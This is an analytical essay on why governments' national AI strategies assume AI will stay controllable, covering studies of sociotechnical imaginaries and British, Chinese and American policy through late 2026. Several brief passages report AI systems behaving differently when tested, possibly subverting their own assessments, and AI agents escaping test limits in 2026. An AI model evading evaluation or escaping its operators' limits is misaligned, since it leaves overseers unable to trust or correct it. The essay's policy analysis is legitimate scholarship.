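The four governments told much the same story but wanted different things from AI. German officials concentrated on manufacturing, under the label "AI made in Germany", and promised to protect self-determination. The French government promoted AI for humanity, with earlier diagnosis of disease, better care in places short of doctors, and emission-free urban transport. Officials in the first Trump administration described AI as a product of free enterprise that would help American workers if the government removed barriers. The Chinese government wanted to spread AI throughout society, partly to raise living standards and partly to keep order.

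Control came up mainly as something people do to each other with AI. Macron invoked Descartes's hope that people would become the masters and possessors of nature, and he warned of an "Orwellian syndrome" in which technology served authority instead of freedom. Chinese planners wanted AI to promptly detect "group cognition and psychological changes", which is close to what Macron seems to have feared. Neither passage discusses AI that fails to follow its operators' instructions.

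Bareis and Katzenbach conclude that governments were adding to the hype about AI when they should have been assessing it soberly. This criticism holds up only in part, because some predictions of great change that sounded like salesmanship in 2018 were closer to the truth than many sceptics thought. But a prediction can turn out right even if whoever made it had little evidence at the time. The study is also an interpretation, and other readers might have grouped the themes differently.

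### Unstoppable development, controllable products

The first two building blocks make people look almost powerless, but the fourth puts national leaders in charge, which Bareis and Katzenbach call "somewhat inconsistent". If AI is a historical force that sweeps over societies, it is unclear what leaders can decide. They think the contradiction is still useful to politicians. Talk of an uncertain future gives leaders something to do, and talk of a frightening future makes unpopular decisions easier to justify.

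The contradiction is smaller than it looks, because officials could be making three separate claims:

1. Someone will develop AI, whatever this government does.
2. This government can influence how its own country develops and uses AI.
3. People can direct, correct and stop the resulting systems.

The first two are compatible. No town council could have prevented the invention of the car, but councils still decide where people may drive and park. Their rules work only because cars are built so that drivers can steer and brake. Similarly, a government may have full authority over how its hospitals use AI, but it still depends on the systems doing what staff tell them.

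A national AI strategy can therefore present the development of AI as unstoppable while assuming that people will be able to control what each system does. Leaders who promise AI that serves French patients or keeps order in Chinese cities seem to need to assume such control, because they could hardly deliver either with systems that nobody could direct.

However, the step from leadership to controllable products is an inference that Bareis and Katzenbach did not set out to test. None of their four building blocks concerns whether operators can stop a system. Their phrase "transcends human control" means that society seems to have no say in the technology's development. An official who promises leadership might intend only to keep uncontrollable systems off the market.

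A government that believes AI development is inevitable will find such a promise harder to keep. If its officials expect a rival to build a dangerous system anyway, they may see little point in holding back, and they then have to hope that the systems turn out to be controllable. The more firmly a government believes that nobody can stop AI development, the more its strategy depends on the controllability premise.

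The belief may also be partly correct. In 2018 the French government could not have stopped American and Chinese companies from developing AI, so it was reasonable to plan for a world with more AI. The claim is less convincing from American or Chinese officials, because their governments had authority over many of the leading developers, and whether someone would build it depended partly on their own decisions.

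### Other visions, inside and outside government

Paltieli (2022) read the AI strategies of democratic governments as political texts. In his account, the drafters suggest that AI could help democracies with some of their current problems. They treat citizens as independent individuals but also expect them to share personal data for the common good. In this vision, control is largely about who governs the data. However, a country with excellent data rules could still be unable to predict what a model trained on that data will do.

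*The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) reports that Bakiner (2023) analysed 302 responses to the draft of the EU's AI Act to study what people outside government wanted. The respondents disagreed about what AI fundamentally is, whether law can or should guide technology, and how far legislators should intervene in scientific and technical debates. Many also disagreed with the lawmakers. An official vision is therefore not necessarily shared by the whole country. People who answer a consultation usually have a stake in the result, though, so the responses are a poor guide to what most Europeans imagined.

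Interviews with 40 AI specialists in Germany, the United States and China point to a similar variety. The specialists worked in industry, government, universities, the media and civil society, although none of the Chinese interviewees came from the media or civil society. In all three countries, interviewees described AI as a race and feared that their own side was falling behind. Chinese specialists spoke of AI as a trustworthy remedy for many social problems, but some doubted that their country could match American breakthroughs.

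Many interviewees in Germany and the United States, including academics, campaigners and people in the industry, preferred to call AI a tool. They used the word to counter both utopian and apocalyptic stories. It can mean that people should accept responsibility for what they do with AI, or that AI will do only what its users make it do. The second meaning is the controllability premise itself. Some critics of the AI industry therefore seem to share that premise with the governments they criticise. It isn't simply an idea that officials have picked up from companies.

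### Fear, hope and familiar machines

*Normative Entrainment through Affect in National Artificial Intelligence Strategies* (Bucher, Castelló and Fieseler, 2026) examines how European governments use emotion to win support for AI. The researchers collected 22 strategies, totalling 1,068 pages, from 21 countries in the European Economic Area, published between September 2017 and February 2020. One researcher also took part in three committees drafting strategies over six months, and the team interviewed three policy experts who had worked on such documents. This access is valuable because most studies in the field rely on finished texts.

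The team marked passages that seemed to appeal to emotions and grouped them into three narratives. In the first, drafters associate AI with values such as fairness and say it should serve people. In the second, they connect AI with national identity and daily life. Czech officials, for example, pointed out that a Czech writer had coined the word "robot". In the third, they appeal to both fear and hope, then tell particular groups what to do. The Belgian drafters wrote that AI could "set us free", and warned a little later that Belgium might fall behind.

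The second narrative is the most relevant to control. Finnish officials reminded readers that people already asked their phones for advice. Icelandic officials mentioned factory robots, in use since the 1960s, and Cypriot officials compared AI with the steam engine and electricity. Bucher and colleagues argue that such comparisons make AI seem "knowable" and so potentially manageable, and calm the anxiety that other passages create. Bucher and colleagues also suggest that officials may come to believe that methods that worked for earlier machines will work for AI.

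This is a plausible account of how the controllability premise could form without anyone arguing for it. A reader who thinks of AI as a factory robot will probably also imagine a safety fence and an emergency stop button. The comparison was fair for many of the systems on sale in 2019. It is less helpful for a model that, unlike earlier industrial machines, behaves differently when its inputs look like a test.

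The interviews suggest some of the emotion was deliberate. One adviser said the president of one country had imposed the rhetoric. Another complained of media "hysteria" about AI and described the strategy as a way to create a shared mandate for action. On this evidence, officials were trying to calm the public as well as excite it, though three interviews are too few to show how common such motives are.

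Bucher and colleagues checked their reading of the strategies with software that scores sentences as positive, negative or neutral. Most sentences were neutral or positive, but most of the documents contained some negative ones. Most warnings in the Icelandic strategy come near the beginning, those in the Belgian and Austrian strategies are spread throughout, and the German strategy becomes more emotional towards the end. The scores support the claim that hope and fear appear together. The team accepts that they don't show what any reader felt. Software that relies on lists of emotional words may also score a neutral phrase such as "risk assessment" as negative.

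The team also noticed that fear and hope usually came with a claim that technological change was unavoidable. This matches what Bareis and Katzenbach found in four countries and extends it to a much larger group. Schmid and colleagues found that governments present AI's risks as manageable, which the comparisons with familiar machines also suggest. The studies are good evidence of how governments wrote about AI when they first planned for it, but they share some documents, and all the documents predate the most capable systems of 2026.

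### Fear of losing control is an imaginary too

People who fear losing control of AI also imagine a future and organise around it. Jasanoff's definition mentions only desirable futures, but Richter includes attempts to prevent a future as well as to bring one about. The fear has also spread in the way Taylor described. In the 1960s, I. J. Good wrote for a small audience about an intelligence explosion. In September 2023, European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen repeated a warning about the "risk of extinction from AI" in a speech to the European Parliament (Bareis, Ackerl and Heil, 2026).

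Oldenburg and Papyshev compare this vision with two of its rivals. They chose one text to represent each:

- *The Problem* (2025), by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose writers argue that a misaligned superintelligence would disempower or kill everyone. They want an international "off switch" for its development.
- *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), by the investor Marc Andreessen, who believes that technology and free markets can solve any material problem. He sees regulation and pessimism as the danger.
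- The research philosophy (2022) of the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), whose members want technology to serve marginalised communities. They consider refusing to build a harmful system a legitimate choice.

For each text, Oldenburg and Papyshev asked what future the writers want, whom they expect to win and lose, how they see science, and how much choice they think people have. The writers disagree about nearly everything except the last point. Oldenburg and Papyshev find that in every text the future looks fixed unless people adopt the writers' remedy. MIRI's writers expect catastrophe without a global halt, Andreessen expects stagnation without free markets, and DAIR's members expect deeper inequality without a redistribution of power.

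Calling all of this determinism is a little unfair. A doctor who warns that an infection will be fatal without antibiotics isn't a fatalist, because the warning is meant to change what happens. Similarly, MIRI's proposal for an off switch makes sense only if governments can still choose to build one. MIRI rejects the claim of inevitability that Bareis and Katzenbach found in national strategies. It thinks governments can stop the development of superintelligence but that nobody could control it once it was built. Many governments have assumed roughly the opposite, that AI development is inevitable but the result can be controlled.

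Three texts can't support broad conclusions about three movements. MIRI is near one end of opinion among people who worry about loss of control, and a more cautious text would have given a different picture. Andreessen is one investor. DAIR's text is mainly about how to do research and was not written as a plan for governing AI. Oldenburg and Papyshev acknowledge that they offer a snapshot. They see traces of these visions in the policies of several governments, but they don't know how the ideas got there and suggest that other researchers interview the people involved.

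Oldenburg and Papyshev propose that governments set grand visions aside, collect evidence about the effects of AI, test rules on a small scale and revise them. This is sensible advice for many uses of AI, but it relies on the gradual-harm premise. They recognise this problem and reply that most AI failures so far have been observable and not catastrophic, and that regulators of nuclear power learned from accidents and near misses. They leave open whether the comparison with nuclear power holds.

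Bareis and colleagues examined a much larger body of writing on AI beyond human control. They searched two academic databases in September 2024 and narrowed the 233 results to 81 peer-reviewed papers. At least two of the three researchers read each paper. They found many bold claims with little support, frequent comparisons of AI with people, and numerical estimates that made speculation look precise. Almost none of the papers discussed the chips, money, data centres and political conditions that advanced AI would need.

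This is a serious criticism, because a scenario in which AI improves without limit should explain where the electricity comes from. But the sample has gaps. The search left out company reports and papers that have not been peer reviewed, where much technical research on AI safety appears. Search terms such as "rogue AI" probably also favoured dramatic papers. The search took place almost two years before AI agents escaped the limits of their tests in the summer of 2026, so the review doesn't include the best evidence from real incidents. The researchers' account of the politics is also doubtful in places. They name Andreessen among those who helped to bring fears of AI catastrophe into American policy, but Oldenburg and Papyshev use him as the main example of opposition to those fears.

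### What the origin of a belief can show

Learning where a belief came from does not show that it is false. The chemist August Kekulé said that the ring structure of benzene came to him in a daydream about a snake biting its own tail, but chemists accept the structure because it explains their experiments. Similarly, officials may have come to see AI as controllable through comparisons with steam engines, and other people may have come to fear it through science fiction or the writings of a small group of thinkers, but either view could still be right.

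How a belief spread affects how much weight its popularity deserves. If 20 engineers inspect a bridge separately and all approve it, their agreement is much stronger evidence than if one had inspected it and the other 19 had copied the report. Bucher and colleagues found the same storylines in one European strategy after another. They mention that this may be because officials who stick to familiar wording are less likely to attract blame. The dozens of governments that write as if people will stay in control of AI may therefore be repeating a few early judgements. The same caution applies to open letters about extinction, because many signatories have read the same books.

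## Why the assumptions persist

An assumption may last because it keeps working. Almost everyone who has tried to switch off an AI product has succeeded, so officials have some reason to expect the same of the next one. But governments also assume continued control when they plan for far more capable systems, sometimes while admitting that nobody fully understands how those systems work. There are several possible explanations, and each predicts that certain things will not happen.

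### Lock-in

Bareis and Katzenbach end their study of national AI strategies with a warning about "lock-in", the process by which money, institutions and promises committed to one expected future make other futures harder to choose. After a leader promises that AI will transform the country, the government pays for research centres, companies and infrastructure to make that happen. The people who work there and the politicians who staked their reputations on the promised future come to depend on it, so they have more to lose by doubting it.

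Katzenbach described the same chain in an interview with HIIG, *I miss imaginaries that spell out ideas of AI as a public good* (2019). He said that "investments ask for return" and that politicians have to keep their promises. President Macron, for example, planned to spend €1.5 billion on AI during his term, mostly on research and industrial projects. A laboratory director who depends on that money has little reason to ask whether a project it funds should exist.

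The evidence for lock-in is weaker than the argument for it. Bareis and Katzenbach wrote only that government spending "might even lead to" lock-in, which they did not measure. They expected opposition, patent disputes and changes of government to get in the way, and noted that American AI policy changed substantially when Donald Trump first took office. Katzenbach also conceded that the strategies contained few concrete measures and that their effect on policy was hard to evaluate.

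Their argument is also about adopting AI, not whether people can control it. The two are connected, because serious doubt about control could stop a project that many people depend on. But commitment to a project can also make people care more about its safety. Airlines that have spent billions on aircraft pay for inspections partly because a crash would frighten passengers away.

If lock-in is the main cause, governments that have spent heavily on AI should find it harder to change course than those that have spent little. They may still talk about the risks, since doing so doesn't involve the expense of cancelling a half-built data centre. America's AI Action Plan fits this pattern because it recommends rapid adoption despite expressing doubts about control, though rivalry with China could explain that recommendation equally well.

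### Plans as reassurance

In *Mission Improbable* (1999), the sociologist Lee Clarke studied how companies and governments plan for enormous disasters. He called some of their plans "fantasy documents", because they had no chance of working but served as symbols of control and order. His subjects included plans to rebuild society after a nuclear war and to evacuate huge numbers of people after a meltdown. Clarke points out that the planners had no experience to draw on, yet people presented the plans as promises they could keep.

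Clarke had seen one such plan fail. After the oil tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in Alaska in 1989, a state official told the head of Alyeska, the company responsible for the immediate response, to prepare aircraft with chemicals for dispersing the oil. On a research trip that July, Clarke learned that some of the aircraft and chemicals were as far away as Arizona.

Organisations write such plans to reassure people that they can deal with emergencies, as Guillén (2001) puts it in a review of the book. Once the plan exists, people stop worrying and nobody checks whether it would work.

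Downer (2013), in *Disowning Fukushima*, asks why people still trust such assurances after a disaster. Before 2011, experts often put the chance of a severe accident at about one per reactor every 100,000 years. With roughly 440 reactors worldwide, that means one every 230 years or so, but Chernobyl and Fukushima were only 25 years apart. Yet the number of reactors planned, proposed or under construction rose from 547 before Fukushima to 558 by early 2012.

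Downer found four arguments that protected the credibility of the estimates. The right-hand column below gives invented examples of how an official might use the same arguments after AI agents escaped from a test.

| Defence | After Fukushima | After an AI incident |
|---|---|---|
| The assessment did not fail | The tsunami was bigger than anything the plant was designed for | People stopped the agents, so control held |
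| The failure says little about other cases | The reactors were old and Japanese regulation was unusually poor | This was a test, not a product on sale |
| People broke the rules | The operator had covered up safety breaches | Staff gave the agents too much access |
| Experts have fixed the problem | Regulators revised their assessments to take better account of flooding | The laboratory has tightened its controls |

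Any of these replies may be true. Downer accepts that scientists shouldn't abandon a theory at the first contrary result, since somebody who finds that water boils at 98°C probably has a faulty thermometer. But it is a problem when experts need a new excuse after every accident. A government could guard against this by writing down in advance what kind of incident would make it give up its assumption.

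Clarke and Downer published these works before governments began writing national AI strategies, and researchers seem to have applied them to AI rarely, if at all. The comparison is therefore an imperfect analogy. Nuclear regulators had an estimate of accident risk to defend, while governments have no accepted estimate of the chance of losing control of AI. A strategy that never mentions loss of control also cannot contain a fantasy plan for dealing with it. The idea of fantasy documents better fits emergency plans, such as a promise to shut down a dangerous model that is already running in several countries.

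The closest parallels in AI concern companies. MIRI's *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence* accuses leading developers of communicating "in ways that hide the hard problems". It adds that an AI system might actively subvert its own assessment, unlike the systems that other industries assess. MIRI is not a neutral critic, since it wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence, but that doesn't make the point wrong.

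In *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, Mengesha (2026) also finds that companies' safety policies implicitly assume that prevention will succeed, but attributes this to ordinary incentives. A company that prepares for failure pays the cost itself, while the benefits go to everyone. Vague commitments also leave it more room to bargain with regulators and competitors. On this account, companies could neglect emergency planning even if nobody wanted to reassure the public.

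A government that mainly wanted to reassure people would avoid testing its plans and keep quiet about failures. Britain's AI Security Institute has reported an accident in its own tests, which counts against that explanation in Britain's case. Germany and Japan changed their nuclear policies after Fukushima, so governments don't always keep reassuring people after a disaster. Downer also warns against suspecting deception too quickly, because complicated technical claims can be genuinely ambiguous.

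### The difficulty of early control

In 1980 the British scholar David Collingridge described what is now called the Collingridge dilemma. While a technology is new, society can change it easily but doesn't know what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, the technology has become part of daily life and is slow and expensive to change. For example, a town could have planned for fewer cars in 1910, but few people then foresaw traffic jams and smog. By 1970 the problem was obvious, but the suburbs had spread so far that people could not get to work without driving.

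Collingridge argued that the power to act declines while people wait. The "evidence dilemma" instead concerns the risk of acting before the evidence is good enough. At first, officials assume that AI is controllable because they have seen little evidence against it. Later, they may have the evidence but find that hospitals, banks and tax offices can no longer work without the systems. The assumption then persists because giving it up would mean admitting to a problem that officials cannot fix without disrupting these services.

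Governments can sometimes overcome the dilemma. From the late 1980s, they phased out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, although makers of refrigerators and aerosols relied on them. This was easier because industry could develop substitutes. Collingridge recommended keeping technologies flexible so that people could correct mistakes easily.

In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) make a similar proposal for AI, that governments avoid overregulation in the short term while building up their capacity to act. They acknowledge that deep uncertainty makes delay tempting, but that delay has its own risks. Collingridge's dilemma explains much here only if governments find it hard to change AI systems that millions of people already rely on.

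### Whether governments got the idea from companies

Officials may also have taken their assumptions from the companies that build AI. Barkett (2026), in *The Compulsory Imaginary*, compares two essays from autumn 2024, *The Intelligence Age* by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and *Machines of Loving Grace* by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Altman's runs to about 1,000 words and reads like a prophecy. Amodei's is about ten times as long and much more cautious in tone. Barkett argues that both nevertheless do four things:

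- They distance themselves from hype, then make enormous predictions. Amodei criticises leaders who talk like prophets before imagining a doubled human lifespan.
- They describe advanced AI as the next step in history. Altman reduces decades of choices and investment to "deep learning worked".
- They acknowledge risks without letting these change the forecast.
- They describe a future that seems to need companies like theirs, while hardly mentioning their commercial interests.

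Barkett expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have reasons to tell different stories because they compete, and reads the similarity as suggesting that their position in the industry pushes them towards this kind of vision. But competitors often copy one another, and both companies gain if the public expects AI to be important. Barkett concedes that imitation and shared market pressures may explain part of the resemblance.

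The comparison cannot show that governments adopted the vision. It covers two essays and no government documents, and Barkett says it provides no evidence about how readers responded. Chinese, French and American officials were already calling AI inevitable in 2017 and 2018, so the 2024 essays can't have caused that, though earlier corporate publicity might have. To show influence, a researcher would need to trace an idea from a company's proposal through official drafts to the published strategy.

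Companies have also publicly doubted their control over future AI systems, as OpenAI did in September 2026. If governments were only repeating what companies told them, they should have repeated those doubts too. Governments may instead repeat only the parts of the corporate vision that suit them, but then their own interests explain why the assumptions persist.

### Explanations that need no shared vision

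Competition between states gives governments a reason to act as if AI will stay controllable, even if their officials privately doubt it. A government that slows down alone takes on all the disadvantages of doing so, while its rivals may still build the same dangerous system. Company policies show the same pressure. Mengesha notes that under a proposal from Anthropic, a developer could relax its safeguards if another had already passed the same capability threshold without those safeguards.

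Talk of a race can also help start one. Leicht's *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy of AI Securitisation* discusses predictions that national security agencies will take over decisions about AI. Leading developers may welcome this because close ties to the government would keep out new competitors, and defence contractors may welcome it because they would win more work. Even people worried about AI safety may use the language of security to win over a government that dislikes regulation. Others then prepare for the change, which helps bring it about. Leicht thought this was avoidable. When President Trump presented Stargate, a $500 billion private investment in computing power, he spoke almost entirely about civilian benefits and risks.

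Companies that sell AI have a financial reason to tell officials that it is under control. They also have the money and expertise to supply governments with ready-made policies. In one essay, Amodei announced that Anthropic was publishing a legislative proposal on testing advanced models and a policy framework for job losses, and intended to give them "substantial financial backing".

However, companies don't always lobby for fewer limits, and Amodei's proposal would have governments test models. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Three Labs With a Plan and A Memorandum*, writes that OpenAI called for international coordination so that developers could slow down if safety required it. Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had already made similar calls. These calls are hard to reconcile with the idea that industry simply persuades governments not to worry. But they commit companies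 to little while no agreement exists, so what companies do about particular bills is better evidence.

The assumptions may persist because officials looked at the evidence, found it inconclusive and carried on with their existing plans. This is understandable, since they can't prepare for every danger that experts disagree about.

Uncertainty can also discourage governments from cooperating. Mengesha describes experiments in which players must jointly contribute enough to prevent a catastrophe. When they don't know how much is enough, contributions collapse, even among players who understand the danger and would prefer to cooperate. Each doubts that the others will contribute, so contributing seems pointless. Governments that don't know at what point AI becomes dangerous are in a similar position. More precise evidence could therefore make an agreement easier to reach, even if it didn't make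 the danger look greater.

Short electoral terms help the assumptions persist. A politician who promotes AI can open a data centre before the next election, while a loss of control might happen under somebody else. Voters also seldom reward a government for preventing a disaster.

*National Tech Rhetoric in a Global AI Race* (Bareis, 2025), a dissertation by one of the two researchers behind the lock-in argument, lists re-election, economic growth, military strength, corporate lobbying and constitutional rights among the pressures on governments. Bareis draws on the sociologist Claus Offe, who argued in the 1970s that governments can manage such conflicting demands but can't resolve them. Assuming that AI will stay controllable is convenient because it removes one conflict, letting a minister promise both rapid growth and safety without choosing between them.

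**The conventions of strategy writing.** Someone asked to write a national AI strategy will probably start by reading other countries' strategies. If those have chapters on skills, data and computing power, the new one will too. They may all lack a chapter on what to do if control fails, in which case the writer never has to consider the question.

Research on organisations may help explain why these assumptions persist. *Between Niti and Nyaya* (2026), a paper on AI governance, draws on findings that organisations under uncertainty reuse routines and look for solutions close to the ones they already have. They also adopt structures that signal conformity to accepted rules. In a 2019 interview, Katzenbach said that national strategies were partly a way of "jumping the bandwagon".

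### What each explanation predicts

These explanations can all be partly true, but they give different answers about when governments should start to doubt that AI will stay controllable.

| Explanation | The assumption should weaken when | Evidence against the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Lock-in | Governments and investors write off their projects | Heavy spenders change course as easily as light spenders |
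| Reassurance | The public stops accepting untested plans | Governments test their plans and publish the failures |
| Difficulty of early control | Substitutes make it cheap to change course | Governments easily change systems that people depend on |
| Corporate visions | Companies change their story | Governments held the assumption first, or keep it after companies express doubt |
| Competition | Rivals agree limits and can check compliance | The assumption is just as strong where there is no race, or survives a working agreement |
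| Lobbying | Companies want stricter rules or lose influence | Governments resist limits that the companies support |
| Honest uncertainty | Convincing new evidence appears | Governments accept the evidence but change nothing |
| Short electoral terms | Politicians expect harm before the next election | Governments that face no competitive elections assume the same |
| Writing conventions | An influential template adds a section on loss of control | The assumption is just as common in budgets and other documents that follow no such template |

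Short electoral terms can't fully explain why the assumptions persist, because China's 2017 plan also depended on people being able to control AI, and China's leaders don't face competitive national elections. Chinese officials do, however, have targets to meet and careers to think about.

Competition to build the most powerful systems can't be the whole explanation either. Iceland and Cyprus are not competing to build them, but their strategies compared AI with familiar machines that people had learned to manage. Small countries do compete to adopt AI quickly, which might explain these cases, but the habit of copying other strategies explains them at least as well.

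To test whether competition or uncertainty better explains why the assumption persists, researchers need to track the order of events. If rivals agreed on limits without any new evidence of danger, and then planned more carefully for a loss of control, competition would be the better explanation. Uncertainty would be the better explanation if new evidence changed a government's plans while its rivals raced ahead. But a frightening accident might produce both new evidence and an agreement within weeks, and researchers could then not easily tell which had weakened the assumption.

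Governments' statements may also differ from their actions. For example, a prime minister might give a speech about losing control of AI but leave every budget and deadline unchanged. The speech would suggest that new evidence had changed the government's beliefs, but the unchanged budgets and deadlines would suggest that lock-in or competition still determined its actions.

### Criticism of the imaginaries approach

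Research on sociotechnical imaginaries faces three main objections. The most serious is that its claims are hard to refute. When Amodei criticises grand predictions and then makes some, Barkett calls this evidence of "how structurally powerful the imaginary is". When Altman spends a single sentence on risk, Barkett treats it as a shorter version of the same move. A critic could fairly ask what either of them could have written that would count against the theory.

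Barkett considers an acknowledgement of risk genuine if it narrows the claims that follow or introduces real alternatives. The same test works on national strategies. The American plan's admission that developers poorly understand AI led to a proposed research programme but not to a recommendation of slower adoption, so its effect was limited. The test makes the approach easier to check, although readers might still disagree about how much an admission changed.

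Another objection is that researchers choose texts that are easy to quote. Bareis and Katzenbach used 14 documents from four prominent countries, and Barkett used two essays. Speeches by presidents and chief executives contain more grand visions than procurement rules do, so a researcher who reads mostly speeches will find many. Barkett replies that comparing texts of the same type is fairer, since a shareholder letter and a public essay would differ anyway. This is a good reason to compare the two essays, but it doesn't make them representative of what the companies say elsewhere.

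Researchers may also mistake rhetoric for belief. Bareis, who works in the field himself, thinks "imaginary" is often too generous a word, because governments also use hype to win votes, attract investment or impress rivals. He compares this with the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's account of "bullshit", in which speakers don't care whether what they say is true. If he is right, a minister who promises controllable AI may not have any vision of the future.

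Defenders can reply that imaginaries concern what people say in public and build institutions around, so nobody has to prove what a minister privately thinks. Barkett adds that when the heads of AI companies write as stewards of humanity's future, they help create that role for themselves, and with it new interests to protect. That may be so, but OpenAI and Anthropic would have had reason to please investors and regulators even without that role.

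Claims about effects need more evidence than claims about wording. Oldenburg and Papyshev set out to analyse how stories about AI risk "constrain government decisions and actions", but comparing three texts can't show that any government would have decided differently without those stories. The original study of nuclear power had stronger evidence of effects because it compared how two governments responded to the same accidents.

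### What the approach adds

Competition and lobbying can explain why a government hurries to develop AI, but not what it wants AI to do. France and China both feared falling behind, but French officials stressed the public good, while Chinese planners put more weight on social order. These goals affect which failures of control a government would notice. A government that sees AI as a means of keeping order may watch closely for misuse by citizens, and less closely for systems that mislead the officials who run them.

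The approach also helps explain why people with no financial or electoral stake in AI, such as the campaigners and academics who call it a tool, may share the assumption that it will stay controllable. But they may be describing only the systems they know.

The simpler explanations account better for why governments keep their plans after someone points out the risk. Competition, a half-finished data centre or a lack of good evidence can each keep a policy in place, with or without a shared vision. A shared vision matters more before that point, when it affects whether anyone thinks to ask if AI can be controlled. But a copied list of chapter headings could have the same effect, and published strategies alone don't show which was responsible.

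Drafts and interviews could help settle why a strategy doesn't discuss losing control of AI. If officials wrote a paragraph about it and a minister deleted it to avoid alarming voters or investors, the cause was political. If officials left the subject out because they found the evidence too thin, the cause was uncertainty. If nobody ever raised the subject, a shared vision or a copied template would be the more likely explanation. To distinguish between those two, researchers could ask the drafters what they had pictured when they wrote about AI and which other strategies they had consulted.

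## How British, Chinese and American positions on control have changed

Leaders in Britain, China and the United States have spoken publicly about human control of AI, and some have changed their positions. Their records provide a way to test the explanations for why governments keep assuming that AI will stay controllable.

A government that doubts AI can be controlled can plan for failure, for instance by keeping a system off the market until someone has shown that it can be stopped. It can also announce that people must stay in control without changing its plans, which still depend on AI being controllable.

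### Britain from 2021 to 2025

In September 2021, more than a year before the release of ChatGPT, the UK government's *National AI Strategy* said that the government took seriously "the long term risk of non-aligned Artificial General Intelligence". The strategy also promised protection from "risks inherent in unsafe future versions of the technology itself", so its concerns went beyond criminal misuse of AI.

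The chapter on governing AI ends with ten actions, and the last two deal with this risk. Officials were to assess long-term safety across government, partly by finding out how much technical expertise the government had. They were also to work with researchers and the security services on how to "anticipate and prevent catastrophic risks". Neither action came with a budget or a deadline, and officials had no instructions for what to do if they concluded that nobody knew how to control such a system. This modest effort was defensible in 2021, when AGI seemed remote. But the rest of the strategy, which aimed to make Britain an "AI and science superpower", did not depend on what officials found.

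The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes a 2023 meeting in Downing Street between Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Sunak recalled that the pace of development "was surprising even to them". That November he hosted a summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park and announced the institute that is now the AI Security Institute.

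In a paper on frontier AI from the same period, the UK government argued that a model's risks come from what it can do and how people use it, so a model could be dangerous without being AGI. This removed one excuse for delay, that AGI had not yet arrived. Within about two years, Britain had gone from two unfunded actions to an institute that could test models but could not order companies to stop using them.

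The emphasis changed again under the Labour government elected in 2024. The *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025), which Matt Clifford wrote for the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, describes investment in AI as an "asymmetric bet". If progress slows, Britain will still benefit from using existing systems. If it continues, countries with leading AI companies will help decide how the technology develops, and the rest will have to accept the result. Clifford therefore judged the risks of investing too little to be "much greater than the risks from the opposite".

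In describing the bet, Clifford leaves out a future in which AI keeps improving and people lose control of it, so that extra computing power does not bring the promised growth. He could reply that Britain is too small to cause such an outcome by investing, and that having leading companies would give it more influence over safety, a benefit he does mention. These are reasonable answers, but he never listed this possibility, so he didn't need to give them. He was not planning for weak systems, since he expected the computing power used to train leading models to grow about 10,000-fold between 2024 and 2029, as it had over the previous five years.

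Clifford recommended expanding the public computing resource for AI research at least 20-fold by 2030. The government agreed and, according to SCL's *UK Government issues response to the AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025), would start by building a new facility to double the existing capacity. Clifford also wanted continued funding for the safety institute, but Hogan Lovells' *Unpacking the UK’s AI Opportunities Action Plan* describes a shift in tone from "safety and risk" to "opportunity and growth".

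A month later the government renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Computing's *UK’s AI Safety Institute drops ‘safety’* linked this to Britain's refusal to sign the Paris declaration that week, and took both as signs that the government wanted innovation with few restrictions. The technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said in the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* that the institute's work "won't change". The announcement was mostly about weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and included a new team on criminal misuse.

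However, loss of control remained part of the institute's work after the renaming, though the government gave it less prominence. Ten days later, in the last paragraph of a letter to the chair of a parliamentary committee, Kyle (2025) wrote that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people misusing them, and that the country could not afford to ignore this.

Labour's 2024 manifesto promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies" that build the most powerful models, but binding rules did not follow. In January 2025 the government was also promising to consult on such models that spring and to give the institute a legal basis, according to A&O Shearman's *Government announces new AI Opportunities Action Plan*. In the summer of 2026, Ritchie's *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level* still urged the government to keep the manifesto promise.

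### The British announcement of November 2026

Andy Burnham became prime minister in July 2026, promising major reform (Cavanaugh and Singer, Carnegie Endowment, 2026). At first he spoke about AI much as his predecessor's ministers had. In their April 2026 open letter, *AI cyber threats*, Kendall and Jarvis had warned business leaders that new models could do hacking work that used to require rare expertise. They were worried about what attackers would do with AI.

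AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe* describes an exchange in Parliament in September. When MPs asked about the dangers of AI, Prime Minister Burnham acknowledged "risks to national security". Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, had put the chance of AI threatening human survival within ten years at more than 10%, and the Financial Times had reported that Anthropic was withholding its latest model from the institute. AI agents had also escaped the limits of tests in July and August.

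On 30 November Burnham went much further, telling a committee of MPs that recursive self-improvement had "come a lot closer in recent months" and that he wanted human control "at every level" of AI development, according to ABC News' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). He hopes the G20 countries will sign a "Manchester Compact", based on his four guardrails, at a summit in November 2027, during Britain's presidency of the group.

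Burnham also set up a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and offered other countries the AI Security Institute's expertise. In 2025 the institute took instructions from the technology secretary. The institute says it is now part of the Cabinet Office, which puts it closer to the prime minister.

It is hard to tell how much of the new money is for keeping AI under control. The £500 million in the Budget comes on top of £200 million from the last spending review, but the Prime Minister's Office does not say how much of either sum is for testing advanced models and how much is for ordinary cyber defence. Much of the announcement concerns a cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions, which Burnham said had involved AI tools. He ordered an investigation and a review of every department's defences. These are sensible responses to an attack, but they don't address how to control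 a model that is improving itself.

The British government has continued to invest in AI capability. It still aims to spend £1.5 billion of public money on computing power, more than twice the £700 million for testing and security combined. The comparison is rough because safety researchers can also use public computers, and the sums may cover different periods.

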